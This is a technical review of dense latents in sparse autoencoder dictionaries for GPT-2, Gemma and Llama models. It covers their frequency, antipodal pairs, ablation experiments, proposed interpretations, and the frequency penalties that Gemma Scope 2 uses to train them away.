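Dense latents make up a small share of the latents in the public dictionaries, but they appear in dictionaries for both GPT-2 and Gemma, and some track the same thing in both models. There is good evidence that dense latents reflect directions in which the model's activations vary, but weaker evidence that a particular dense latent matches a feature of the model. More than half of them are still unexplained.

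### Rates

Sun and colleagues measured the share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, using Neuronpedia's firing frequencies for the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries. They applied density thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 30% of tokens. The share stays below about 2% in every layer, even at the 5% threshold.

From layer 5 to layer 23, the share of latents above each threshold hardly changes. Layers 0 to 4 have occasional spikes in the shares above 5% and 10%, but not in those above 20% and 30%. Most of the latents behind the spikes respond to parts of speech, and Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to chance differences between training runs. Both can be true because runs may divide the same class of words differently. If a class covers 12% of tokens, one run may learn a single latent for it, while another learns two that each fire on 6%. The number of dense latents rises again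 in the last two layers.

Other figures in the same paper give a rough count for the final layer, layer 25. One group of 21 latents makes up 20% of the dense latents there, so there must be about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. A similar calculation for another group gives about 120. Even 105 dense latents add at least 10.5 to L0. For comparison, the layer 12 dictionary on Neuronpedia has a total L0 of about 80.

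| Dictionaries | Width | Latents above 10% | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 | 16,384 | About 105 | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU and TopK tests by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 131k | Fewer than 79 | Below 0.06% |
| Llama Scope, narrow | 32,768 | Fewer than 500 | Below 1.5% |
| Llama Scope, wide | 131,072 | Fewer than 500 | Below 0.4% |

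The Llama Scope rows give only an upper limit, calculated from an L0 of 50, on the share of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The Llama Scope paper plots firing frequencies for layers 7, 15 and 23 but does not report that share.

The share of latents that are dense differs by a factor of ten between the two Gemma rows, but the number differs much less. This is consistent with dense latents representing a limited number of frequent variables, since a wider dictionary would then not have more of them. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ. But Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B have a separate cluster of very frequent latents at every width from 16,384 to 524,288.

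### The densest latents in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents one by one in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries were trained with different widths and other settings, but the same four latents kept appearing.

| Firing frequency | Where the latent is most active |
|---|---|
| About 40% | Late in the context |
| About 35% | Early in the context, except on the first token |
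| About 30% | On the first token |
| About 20% | In repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves |

The two densest latents could be the two halves of a single position variable. In a 64-token context, one would fire on about 26 positions (40% of tokens) and the other on about 22 (35%), leaving about 16 in the middle where neither fires. The actual pattern is less regular, because both latents grow stronger gradually and TopK cuts off their weaker activations.

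The first-token latent usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token. It also fires on many later tokens, with much smaller values that follow no visible pattern. Only one token in 64 (1.6%) is a first token, so about 95% of the latent's firings must be on other tokens. Gao and colleagues suspect that these other firings are interference from features whose directions overlap slightly with the first-token direction. If so, the latent represents a real, sparse feature and is dense only because of noise. A threshold of 10 would remove most of its firings without losing the feature.

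The repetition latent has a similar problem. Its strongest activations are clearly on repetitive text, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated to repetition. For both latents, a label based on the strongest examples would describe only a small part of what they do.

### Opposite latents as an optimisation failure

Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to belong to such a pair. The less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable, and they conjectured that the pairs were symptoms of optimisation failure, with one latent cancelling spurious activations of the other.

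Cancellation works only if both latents fire on the same token. If interference gives the first-token latent a value of 2 in the middle of a text, an opposite latent with a value of 2 would remove the error but take up another of the $k$ places. If the two latents instead split a single variable, as the theory of dense variables predicts, they should never fire together.

The encoder directions help decide between these explanations. In OpenAI's TopK dictionaries, the pre-activation of a latent is $w_i \cdot (x - b)$, with no separate encoder bias. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions and one has a pre-activation of 2, the other has −2, so they cannot both fire. Two latents can therefore cancel only if their decoder directions are opposite and their encoder directions are not. Gao and colleagues report only the decoder similarity, which fits either explanation.

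Sun and colleagues measured both directions. Their antipodality score for latent $i$ is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \operatorname{sim}(w_i, w_j)\cdot \operatorname{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $w$ an encoder direction and $d$ a decoder direction. Two latents with an encoder similarity of −0.96 and a decoder similarity of −0.97 have a product of 0.93. With the same decoder similarity and an encoder similarity of +0.5, as a cancelling pair might have, the product is −0.49. Chance is unlikely to produce a high score. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, and the product of two such numbers is close to zero.

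Most dense latents had antipodality scores above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1. The relationship between density and antipodality held in JumpReLU dictionaries for layers 16 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in TopK dictionaries for layer 25 of Gemma and layer 11 of GPT-2.

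These scores and the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, in which most pairs never fired together, count against cancellation as the general explanation for opposite latents. Cancellation could still explain some of the pairs in OpenAI's layer 8 dictionaries, and counting how often their members fire together would show whether it does. It also matters less that one member of a pair looks uninterpretable. For example, if a direction measures how repetitive a text is, the latent for the low end would fire on all kinds of ordinary text and appear to follow no pattern.

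### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents are a by-product of training, they should appear whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with TopK dictionaries trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText:

1. Train a dictionary and identify its dense latents, using firing frequencies over 100 million tokens.
2. Find the subspace that these latents span, and remove it from every activation.
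3. Train a new dictionary on what is left.
4. As a control, choose an equal number of latents that are not dense, remove their subspace instead, and train another dictionary.

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it means replacing each activation with

$$x' = x - UU^\top x$$

They did this at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. In both cases, almost no dense latents appeared after the dense subspace was removed, while the control dictionaries still had many. Whether training produces dense latents therefore depends on whether the activations contain a particular subspace.

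The control matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation. Opposite latents lie on the same line, so 100 dense latents in 50 exact pairs span only 50 dimensions, while 100 sparse latents usually span 100. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions, but less variance because sparse latents are inactive on most tokens. A harder test would remove a subspace that has the same variance but that the dense latents do not span.

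The experiment also cannot distinguish dense features from mixtures of sparse ones. If a dense latent mixes several sparse features that lie in the same few dimensions, removing those dimensions removes the sparse features too. The new dictionary would then have fewer dense latents even though the model has no dense feature in those dimensions.

The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps and then stayed stable, at both widths and in all versions of the experiment, so undertraining is an unlikely cause. However, the number would also level off if training were stuck in a poor solution, so stability alone does not show that a latent is correct.

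### The same subspace in different dictionaries

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace recurs across random seeds but the individual dense latents do not. This makes it hard to argue that an individual latent's direction comes from the language model rather than from the SAE's training.

Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of different layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. They measured principal angles, which are 0° for directions two subspaces share and 90° where the subspaces are perpendicular. The median angle was small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differed sharply from the earlier ones. Lowering the threshold to 10% gave the same three groups of layers but less overlap within them.

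Random sets of 100 non-dense latents had median angles near 90° between all layers. This is a fairly weak comparison, because two random draws of 100 from dictionaries of 16,384 would mostly select different features even if both dictionaries contained the same ones. Some overlap between nearby layers is also expected, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

In all layers, some dense latents point in nearly the same direction as the decoder bias, or nearly the opposite direction. The bias contributes the same amount on every token, so a pair of these latents, one in each direction, can correct that amount where it is wrong. For example, if the bias adds 10 units but the correct amounts for two tokens are 8 and 13, one latent can subtract 2 units on the first token and the other can add 3 on the second. Such a pair would capture real variation, but that variation could be little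 more than a difference in the overall length of the activations.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what the dense latents in Gemma Scope represent. They defined six kinds and an automatic test for each.

| Kind | Test | Cut-off | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the context | 0.4, positive or negative | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs; all layers for the context |
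| Context-binding | Share of changes in topic that go the right way under steering | 75% | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length in a subspace that barely affects token scores | 0.2 | Last layers |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that begin with the same character | 90% | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | How well a word's class predicts whether the latent fires (AUC) | 0.75 | Early layers |
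| First principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variation | 0.75 | One pair, found consistently |

The position test used 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. It projected each model activation onto a latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent fired, so the result describes that direction rather than the latent's firing. A rank correlation of 0.4 is a modest requirement, since position then accounts for about 16% of the variance in the ranks.

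Individual examples are more convincing. In layer 5, latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Inserting extra newlines for formatting does not change its behaviour, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks and not just the newline character. Latent 4341 in the same layer responds to the beginnings of sentences, most strongly in topic sentences. Many latents correlate with both kinds of boundary, so the two are hard to separate.

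Sun and colleagues tested for word classes using 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with every word labeled by part of speech. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of two percentages. For example, if 85% of the tokens on which a latent fires are in the class, and 75% of the tokens on which it doesn't fire are outside the class, the AUC is 0.8.

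Many dense latents in early layers reached about 0.8 for "meaningful words", a class of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This class is so broad that a latent tracking it should be dense. However, the researchers created it after narrower groupings had predicted firing less well, so the figure may be slightly too high. The label also fits one pair in layer 2 only partly, because one latent fires on meaning-heavy words but the other fires on function words and proper nouns.

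Alphabet latents affect the first letter of the next token. To find them, Sun and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, and 21 of them were dense. Latent 30, for example, fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. Only the model's final normalisation separates this layer from the scores, so the weights are a good guide to how these latents affect the output.

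It is less clear why the dense alphabet latents fire so often. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, but only a few percent of English words begin with R, so it must often fire where no such word follows. The other 93 alphabet latents are not dense, and some are much more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. The 10% threshold therefore divides a family of similar latents into dense and non-dense ones.

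Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) reported in an earlier abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, that dense latents align with the main directions of variation in the residual stream. The later paper, which all three also co-wrote, finds that this is only partly true. One opposite pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents have little of their length in even the top five components.

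In layer 12, Sun and colleagues also found that pair in dictionaries with different L0 values and widths, and neither change produced many more latents like it. A blend caused by a badly chosen L0 should have separated or changed direction when L0 changed. The pair therefore passes one of the better tests for a real variable, but nobody has interpreted it.

### Nullspace latents and the model's confidence

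Some directions of the final activation have almost no direct effect on the token scores. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks most, which they call its quasi-nullspace. Earlier research had found that activations are surprisingly large in these directions. A component there can still affect the scores because the model divides the final activation by its root mean square before computing them. A larger component increases the divisor and so reduces all the scores together.

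If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88%. If a nullspace component then doubles the length of the activation, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. The ranking is unchanged, but the prediction is less confident, meaning it has higher entropy.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents (about 66) have more than a fifth of their encoder direction's length in this subspace. Three quarters of these are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all the dense latents in the dictionary. The cut-off is well above the roughly 7% expected for a random direction, but it is still a loose definition of alignment, because a fifth of a direction's length is only 4% of its squared length.

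The passages on which these latents fire are hard to interpret, so Sun and colleagues tested how the latents affect the output. They replaced the activation's component along a decoder direction with a constant taken from the decoder bias, which removes any information that direction carried. They did this on 10,000 tokens for the latents with more than 30% of their length in the subspace, using one latent from each pair, and for 50 randomly chosen latents.

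Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 had the largest effect. The combined activation of 14325 and its opposite, 13748, also correlates strongly with entropy. Removing the line this pair spans made the model more confident. Holding the normalisation divisor at its original value made the effect much smaller, as expected if the line affects entropy by changing the divisor.

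The evidence for the nullspace latents is more complete than for any other dense latents, because the correlation, the intervention and the proposed mechanism all agree. The random latents are a weak comparison, though, since nearly all latents are sparse and removing one usually changes little. Dense latents outside the nullspace would have made a better control. Some nullspace latents also had a negligible effect on entropy, so the label does not explain all the latents that receive it. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these track attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

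### Latents whose topic changes with the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Each seems to have a clear topic within one document, but the topic differs between documents. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are an example. In an article about a closed casino, one fires on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, one fires on passages about healthcare and the other on passages about a press conference.

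Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line works like a register, a slot that holds whichever idea is currently active. They call these latents context-binding and tested them by steering, which means changing an activation while the model writes and observing the result:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a document, and collect the phrases on which each latent of the pair fired for at least five tokens in a row.
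2. Let the model continue the text normally. Ask another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the continuation is closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.
3. Remove the pair's subspace, add one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that document, and generate a new continuation. Repeat with the other latent.
4. Count the cases in which steering changed the verdict, and find the share that changed in the intended direction.

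The analysis included pairs with at least 40 such changes, or flips, and at least one latent that fires on more than 20% of tokens. The share of flips that went the right way was 76.5% for latents 14906 and 14599 in layer 12, and 81.5% for 15275 and 11449 in layer 13. If steering had no consistent direction, about half would go the right way, and a result above the 75% cut-off would occur only about once in 3,000 tries with 40 independent flips. These lines seem to influence what the model writes about.

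The topic seems to depend on the document. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with phrases from the same document, and 53% to 80% unclear when the phrases came from other documents. Explanations written by a language model differed in the same way. When the model was given five examples of latent 7541 from one document, it named specific subjects such as a rock band or childhood trauma, but when the examples came from different documents, it produced vague descriptions such as lists of related items.

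A fixed but abstract meaning could produce the same results. For example, one end of a line could represent background facts and the other the latest development, which in the casino article would be the history of the building and the search for a buyer. Steering would then bring up the right topic within a document, while phrases from different documents would look unrelated because their subjects differ. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general property that is hard to describe. The steering results therefore support the claim that the model uses these lines more strongly than the claim that it uses them as registers.

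### From a subspace to a feature

The tests bear on two separate claims. The first is that the activations contain a subspace that varies on most tokens and that sparse latents represent badly. Retraining without the subspace and finding it again with different random seeds both support this claim. The second is that a given dense latent points along a feature of the model. This claim needs much stronger evidence, because many different sets of latents can span the same subspace.

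Sun and colleagues recognise that dense latents may be combinations of the true directions, but their category tests would not necessarily detect this. Suppose position and another variable are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, and a latent points halfway between their directions. Its component would have a rank correlation of about 0.69 with position, far above the cut-off of 0.4. Even a latent that pointed 65° away from the position direction would pass the position test.

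A subspace may also have no single correct set of directions. In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post that proposes training these latents away, a reader asked whether they might be basis directions for a dense subspace or for a common feature with several dimensions. One of the post's authors thought something like this quite plausible. For example, if a model represented a repeating cycle as a circle in a plane, any two perpendicular lines in that plane would describe it equally well. A latent for either line would fire often and look uninterpretable on its own, even though the plane had a clear meaning.

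Some dense latents may not reflect dense features. Sun and colleagues expect that some are noisy collections of sparse features and say that distinguishing these from latents that reflect dense features is still an open problem. A dense latent can also come from a rare feature, as with OpenAI's first-token latent. Both possibilities are consistent with the finding that most, but not all, dense latents come in opposite pairs.

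The share of dense latents with a label also varies by layer. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. In layer 25, alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents and nullspace latents 40%, so up to 60% have a label if the groups do not overlap. But a label often falls far short of explaining a latent. The nullspace label means only that part of a latent's encoder direction lies in a certain subspace, and not all of these latents affected entropy.

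Nearly all the interpretations come from Gemma 2 2B, with one width and one sparsity setting per layer. Position latents are the main exception, because Gao and colleagues independently found latents for early and late tokens in GPT-2, using a different activation function and different training text. Opposite pairs also appear in both models. The context-binding, nullspace and alphabet latents still need a comparable test in another model family. Llama Scope would be suitable because its dictionaries cover every layer, and the tests for nullspace and alphabet latents require only the weights and firing frequencies.

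The position latents would be a good test of whether individual latents match features. One could train several dictionaries with different seeds, take the dense subspace they share, and fit the direction within it that best predicts position on new text. If the position latents from every seed pointed close to that direction, that would be good evidence that they match the model's own feature. If the direction were stable but the latents scattered around it, the feature would be real but the latents would only approximate it.

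## Training dense latents away

Researchers at Google DeepMind have changed the training loss so that few or no dense latents form. A penalty on firing frequency can do this with a small increase in reconstruction error. It is much less clear what happens to the information the dense latents carried.

### A penalty on frequency

The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on L0, so it penalizes a dense latent no more than many rare latents that together add the same amount to L0.

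Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith made dense latents more expensive in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, one part of a 2025 research update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of tokens in the batch on which latent $i$ fires, and $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens costs $1.2\lambda$, while 300 latents at 0.1% together cost only $0.303\lambda$. Squaring the frequencies without the ordinary term would be simpler, but it would charge very rare latents too little. The dictionary would then have few rare latents as well as few frequent ones.

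Smith and colleagues estimate the slope of the frequency from the pre-activations near each threshold, as in ordinary JumpReLU training. The only change is that the penalty for one more firing is $\lambda(1 + 2\hat{p}_i/p_0)$ instead of $\lambda$. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $7\lambda$ for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens and $1.02\lambda$ for one that fires on 0.1%. A single batch is enough to estimate the frequency for this purpose. In 4,096 tokens, a latent with a true frequency of 10% fires about 410 times, give or take 19.

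For example, suppose two opposite latents represent a normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. In the simplest case, each threshold settles where the square of the pre-activation equals the penalty for one more firing. Values below the threshold are lost unless other latents represent them.

| Penalty | Threshold | Each latent fires on | Share of the variable's variance lost |
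|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | 0.50 | 31% of tokens | 3% |
| With $p_0 = 0.1$ | 1.01 | 16% | 21% |
| With $p_0 = 0.01$ | 1.65 | 5% | 56% |

The loss would be smaller in practice, because researchers would lower $\lambda$ to keep L0 the same. But the example shows that a dense variable can still be represented under the penalty by a pair of latents that respond only to its extremes. Each latent in the last row fires on 5% of tokens, so the pair could easily be mistaken for two unrelated sparse features.

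### Effects on reconstruction and readability

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained from scratch on chat data. They set $p_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01 and compared the resulting dictionaries with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK ones.

Both settings largely eliminated latents with firing frequencies above 10%. The rest of the frequency distribution hardly changed, especially with $p_0 = 0.1$. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated.

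In the readability test, a language model received examples on which a latent fired at various strengths, and some on which it did not fire, and wrote an explanation of the latent. The model then used the explanation to estimate the latent's strongest activation in new passages. The readability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

Dense latents barely affect a plain average of these scores because there are so few of them, so Smith and colleagues also weighted each latent by its firing frequency. For example, a dictionary might have 9,950 latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens and score 0.8, and 50 that each fire on 40% and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.45 because the 50 dense latents account for half of all firings.

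The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though the JumpReLU variants scored slightly lower. On the weighted averages, the penalised dictionaries tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated scored best at low L0. Nearly all the other dictionaries became less readable as L0 rose, but the penalised ones became more readable above a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They also did not test the dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering or probing, so the evidence for better readability comes from a single automated measure.

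### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues used a different form of the penalty for Gemma Scope 2. One term controls L0 and another acts on dense latents:

1. Scale the activations and set the starting thresholds as in the original JumpReLU recipe.
2. Choose a target $L^\star$ for the number of active latents, between 10 and 150 depending on the dictionary, and penalise the squared distance from it.
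3. Estimate each latent's frequency from the batch, and add a second penalty on latents with a high frequency.
4. Raise the sparsity coefficient from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps.
5. For the chat models, start from the finished dictionary for the base model and continue training on chat data, including responses that the chat model generated.

The penalty in step 2 is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

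With a target of 50, a token with 100 active latents has a penalty of $100\lambda$, the same as under the ordinary count. One more active latent on that token adds about $4\lambda$, compared with $\lambda$ under the ordinary count. (McDougall and colleagues say the factor $2/L^\star$ roughly matches the gradients at this point, but by their formula it matches the penalties.) With 60 active latents, one more adds about $0.8\lambda$, and below 50, one more reduces the penalty.

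This term holds L0 near its target but doesn't discourage dense latents, because it depends only on how many latents fire. Close to the target, an additional firing adds almost nothing to the term, whether the latent is rare or dense. The second penalty must therefore remove dense latents on its own. McDougall and colleagues describe that penalty in words but don't give its formula or weight.

With an aggressive setting of the second penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. This measurement used 51.2 million tokens, more than enough to detect any latent that frequent. The plotted frequencies are for residual-stream dictionaries across several model sizes and depths.

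Gemma Scope 2 also uses a Matryoshka loss. The early latents, which have to work without the later ones, fire much more often, as expected if they have to be useful on many tokens. The Matryoshka loss therefore encourages the most general latents to fire often, while the frequency penalty discourages it. Smith and colleagues had listed this combination as untested. McDougall and colleagues adopted it but did not publish a comparison with and without the frequency penalty, so how much the penalty harms Gemma Scope 2 is unknown.

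They also found that less frequent latents were slightly easier to interpret. They tested this by having a language model write an explanation for each latent and then pick out the passages on which the latent fired. The plotted scores cover residual-stream dictionaries at four layers of the base Gemma 3 1B. If these dictionaries have no latents that fire more than 10% of the time, as the suite's frequency results suggest, the finding compares rare latents with moderately frequent ones and is only indirect evidence about dense latents.

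### The dispute over removal

The reasons for removing dense latents are mainly practical. They are hard to interpret, and they use up L0 that could go to latents people understand. A researcher tracing how the model produced an answer would have to account for several unexplained latents on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues object that ad hoc penalties of this kind remove latents that represent dense signals in the model. They would prefer methods that can find both sparse and dense features. Their retraining experiments support the objection for the dense subspace, but they do not show that each dense latent is worth keeping.

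Work at Anthropic gives some further support for keeping dense latents. Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLP outputs of many layers at once. They found plausible interpretations for six, including latents for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. Because the transcoder had 30 million latents, they were surprised that training had not split these broad categories into narrower ones. Unlike the dense latents in sparse autoencoders, these ten did not form opposite pairs, so the result may not apply to the autoencoders that the penalty targets.

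Smith and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think some dense latents may be real and others faults, in which case penalizing frequency alone is too crude. A reader of their post also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter at all, since the standard sparsity loss is at least related to the length of the shortest description of the activations. One of the team replied that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning, provided the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do. This doubt seriously weakens the case for removal, because readability was the only benefit that Smith and colleagues measured.

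### Where the information goes

If training prevents a dictionary from having dense latents, the content of a dense direction can end up in the reconstruction error, the decoder bias or sparser latents.

Total error rose only slightly in the tests on Gemma 2 9B, but much dense information could still have been lost. At a fixed L0, removing a dense latent makes room for many rare ones, and better reconstruction of rare features can offset worse reconstruction of dense ones. A direct test would take the dense subspace from an unpenalised dictionary and measure the error inside it for both the penalised and unpenalised dictionaries. Neither Smith and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report such a test.

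The decoder bias can represent a feature that has the same strength on nearly every token, with a sparse latent representing the exceptions. Because the bias is the same for every token, it cannot represent a variable such as position, which takes many values.

Splitting a dense latent into sparser ones lowers the penalty even if it makes nothing clearer. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for one latent that fires on 40% of tokens and $0.72\lambda$ in total for five that each fire on 8%, though both add the same amount to L0. If the five all followed only the dense direction, they would fire together, so each must also respond to something else, such as the topic. One might fire late in texts about sport and another late in texts about law. Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty may produce several equally uninterpretable latents in this way. The frequency-weighted score partly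 guards against this, because it does not improve if the new latents are as unreadable as the old one and fire as often in total. However, it can improve if the dense information is left in the reconstruction error.

A related kind of division occurs without a frequency penalty. In many language models, a few extremely large activation values make one direction account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on ten models and found that 38 to 106 latents in each were partly aligned with this direction and together reconstructed it. At most 2.6% of these latents had a close match in a dictionary trained from another random seed. A group of latents can therefore reconstruct a direction well even though the individual latents depend on the random seed.

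Delisle and Tan also measured Gemma Scope 2 and found that the share of variance left unexplained was about 2.1 times as high outside the main direction as overall. The dictionaries must therefore reconstruct the main direction better than the rest, so its content has not simply gone into the error. But if the main direction's variance comes from huge values on a few tokens, a rare latent could capture it, so the result does not show what happens to directions that vary on most tokens.

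Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds at selected layers. Researchers could use them to check whether the latents that share a dense direction recur across seeds. They would still need to train a dictionary on Gemma 3 without the penalty to find out which directions would then have dense latents.

### Giving dense directions their own place

Another option is to carry dense directions outside the sparse latents. Delisle and Tan do this for the single direction of greatest variation, $v$, which has length 1:

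1. Find $v$ from a sample of activations.
2. Remove each activation's component along $v$, and train a TopK dictionary on what remains.
3. When using the dictionary, add the original component back to its reconstruction.

In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside $v$ improved most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the error fell by 33.9%. Elsewhere the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%. The method passes one extra number per token that L0 does not count, a small advantage when $k$ is 64. It leaves that number unexplained and handles only one direction. The 24-dimensional linear path for Gemma 2 2B applies the same principle to more directions.

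The path has to be narrow, because one that could carry every dimension would copy the activation and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. Transcoders avoid this problem because their input and output differ. Gemma Scope 2 offers transcoders with a full linear path from the MLP's input to its output, and these reconstruct better at the same L0. McDougall and colleagues do not report whether the path also makes dense latents less common.

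A more modest change is to let latents take negative values, so that one denser latent replaces each opposite pair. Evidence on the quality of such latents is mixed. *AbsTopK* reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU on probing and steering tasks across four language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, the same activation function cut the error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on Pythia-160M, perhaps because of differences in training.

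### Comparing dense rates between suites

About 105 latents in the last-layer Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B fire on more than 10% of tokens, compared with none in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries trained with the aggressive penalty. The penalty alone could explain this difference, so it does not show that Gemma 3 has fewer dense features than Gemma 2.

Training choices can also raise the rate of dense latents. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) changes BatchTopK to select latents using scores such as the L2 norm of their activations. On one layer of Pythia-160M, this produced two to three times as many latents above 10%, with similar reconstruction. The paper considers the higher rate an improvement, citing evidence that dense latents can be meaningful, whereas Gemma Scope 2's training is meant to remove any such latent.

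The activation function also matters for the very densest latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares many dictionaries by how often their densest latent fires. The median was at least 99% for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries but about 60% for TopK. Typically, 0.02% to 0.04% of a dictionary's latents fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in one JumpReLU dictionary for Pythia the share was 10.18%. At a width of 4,096, those latents alone would bring the L0 to at least 375, which is hardly sparse.

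Researchers can therefore learn about a language model from a dense rate only if they also know the activation function, L0 and any frequency penalty. Counting the latents that fire on more than 5% and 1% of tokens also helps, because a penalty aimed at 10% may leave many latents just below that threshold. Researchers can also look for pairs with opposite directions among these moderately frequent latents. If a pair lies along the same line as a dense pair in an unpenalised dictionary, the penalised dictionary still represents the dense variable, except for its middle values.
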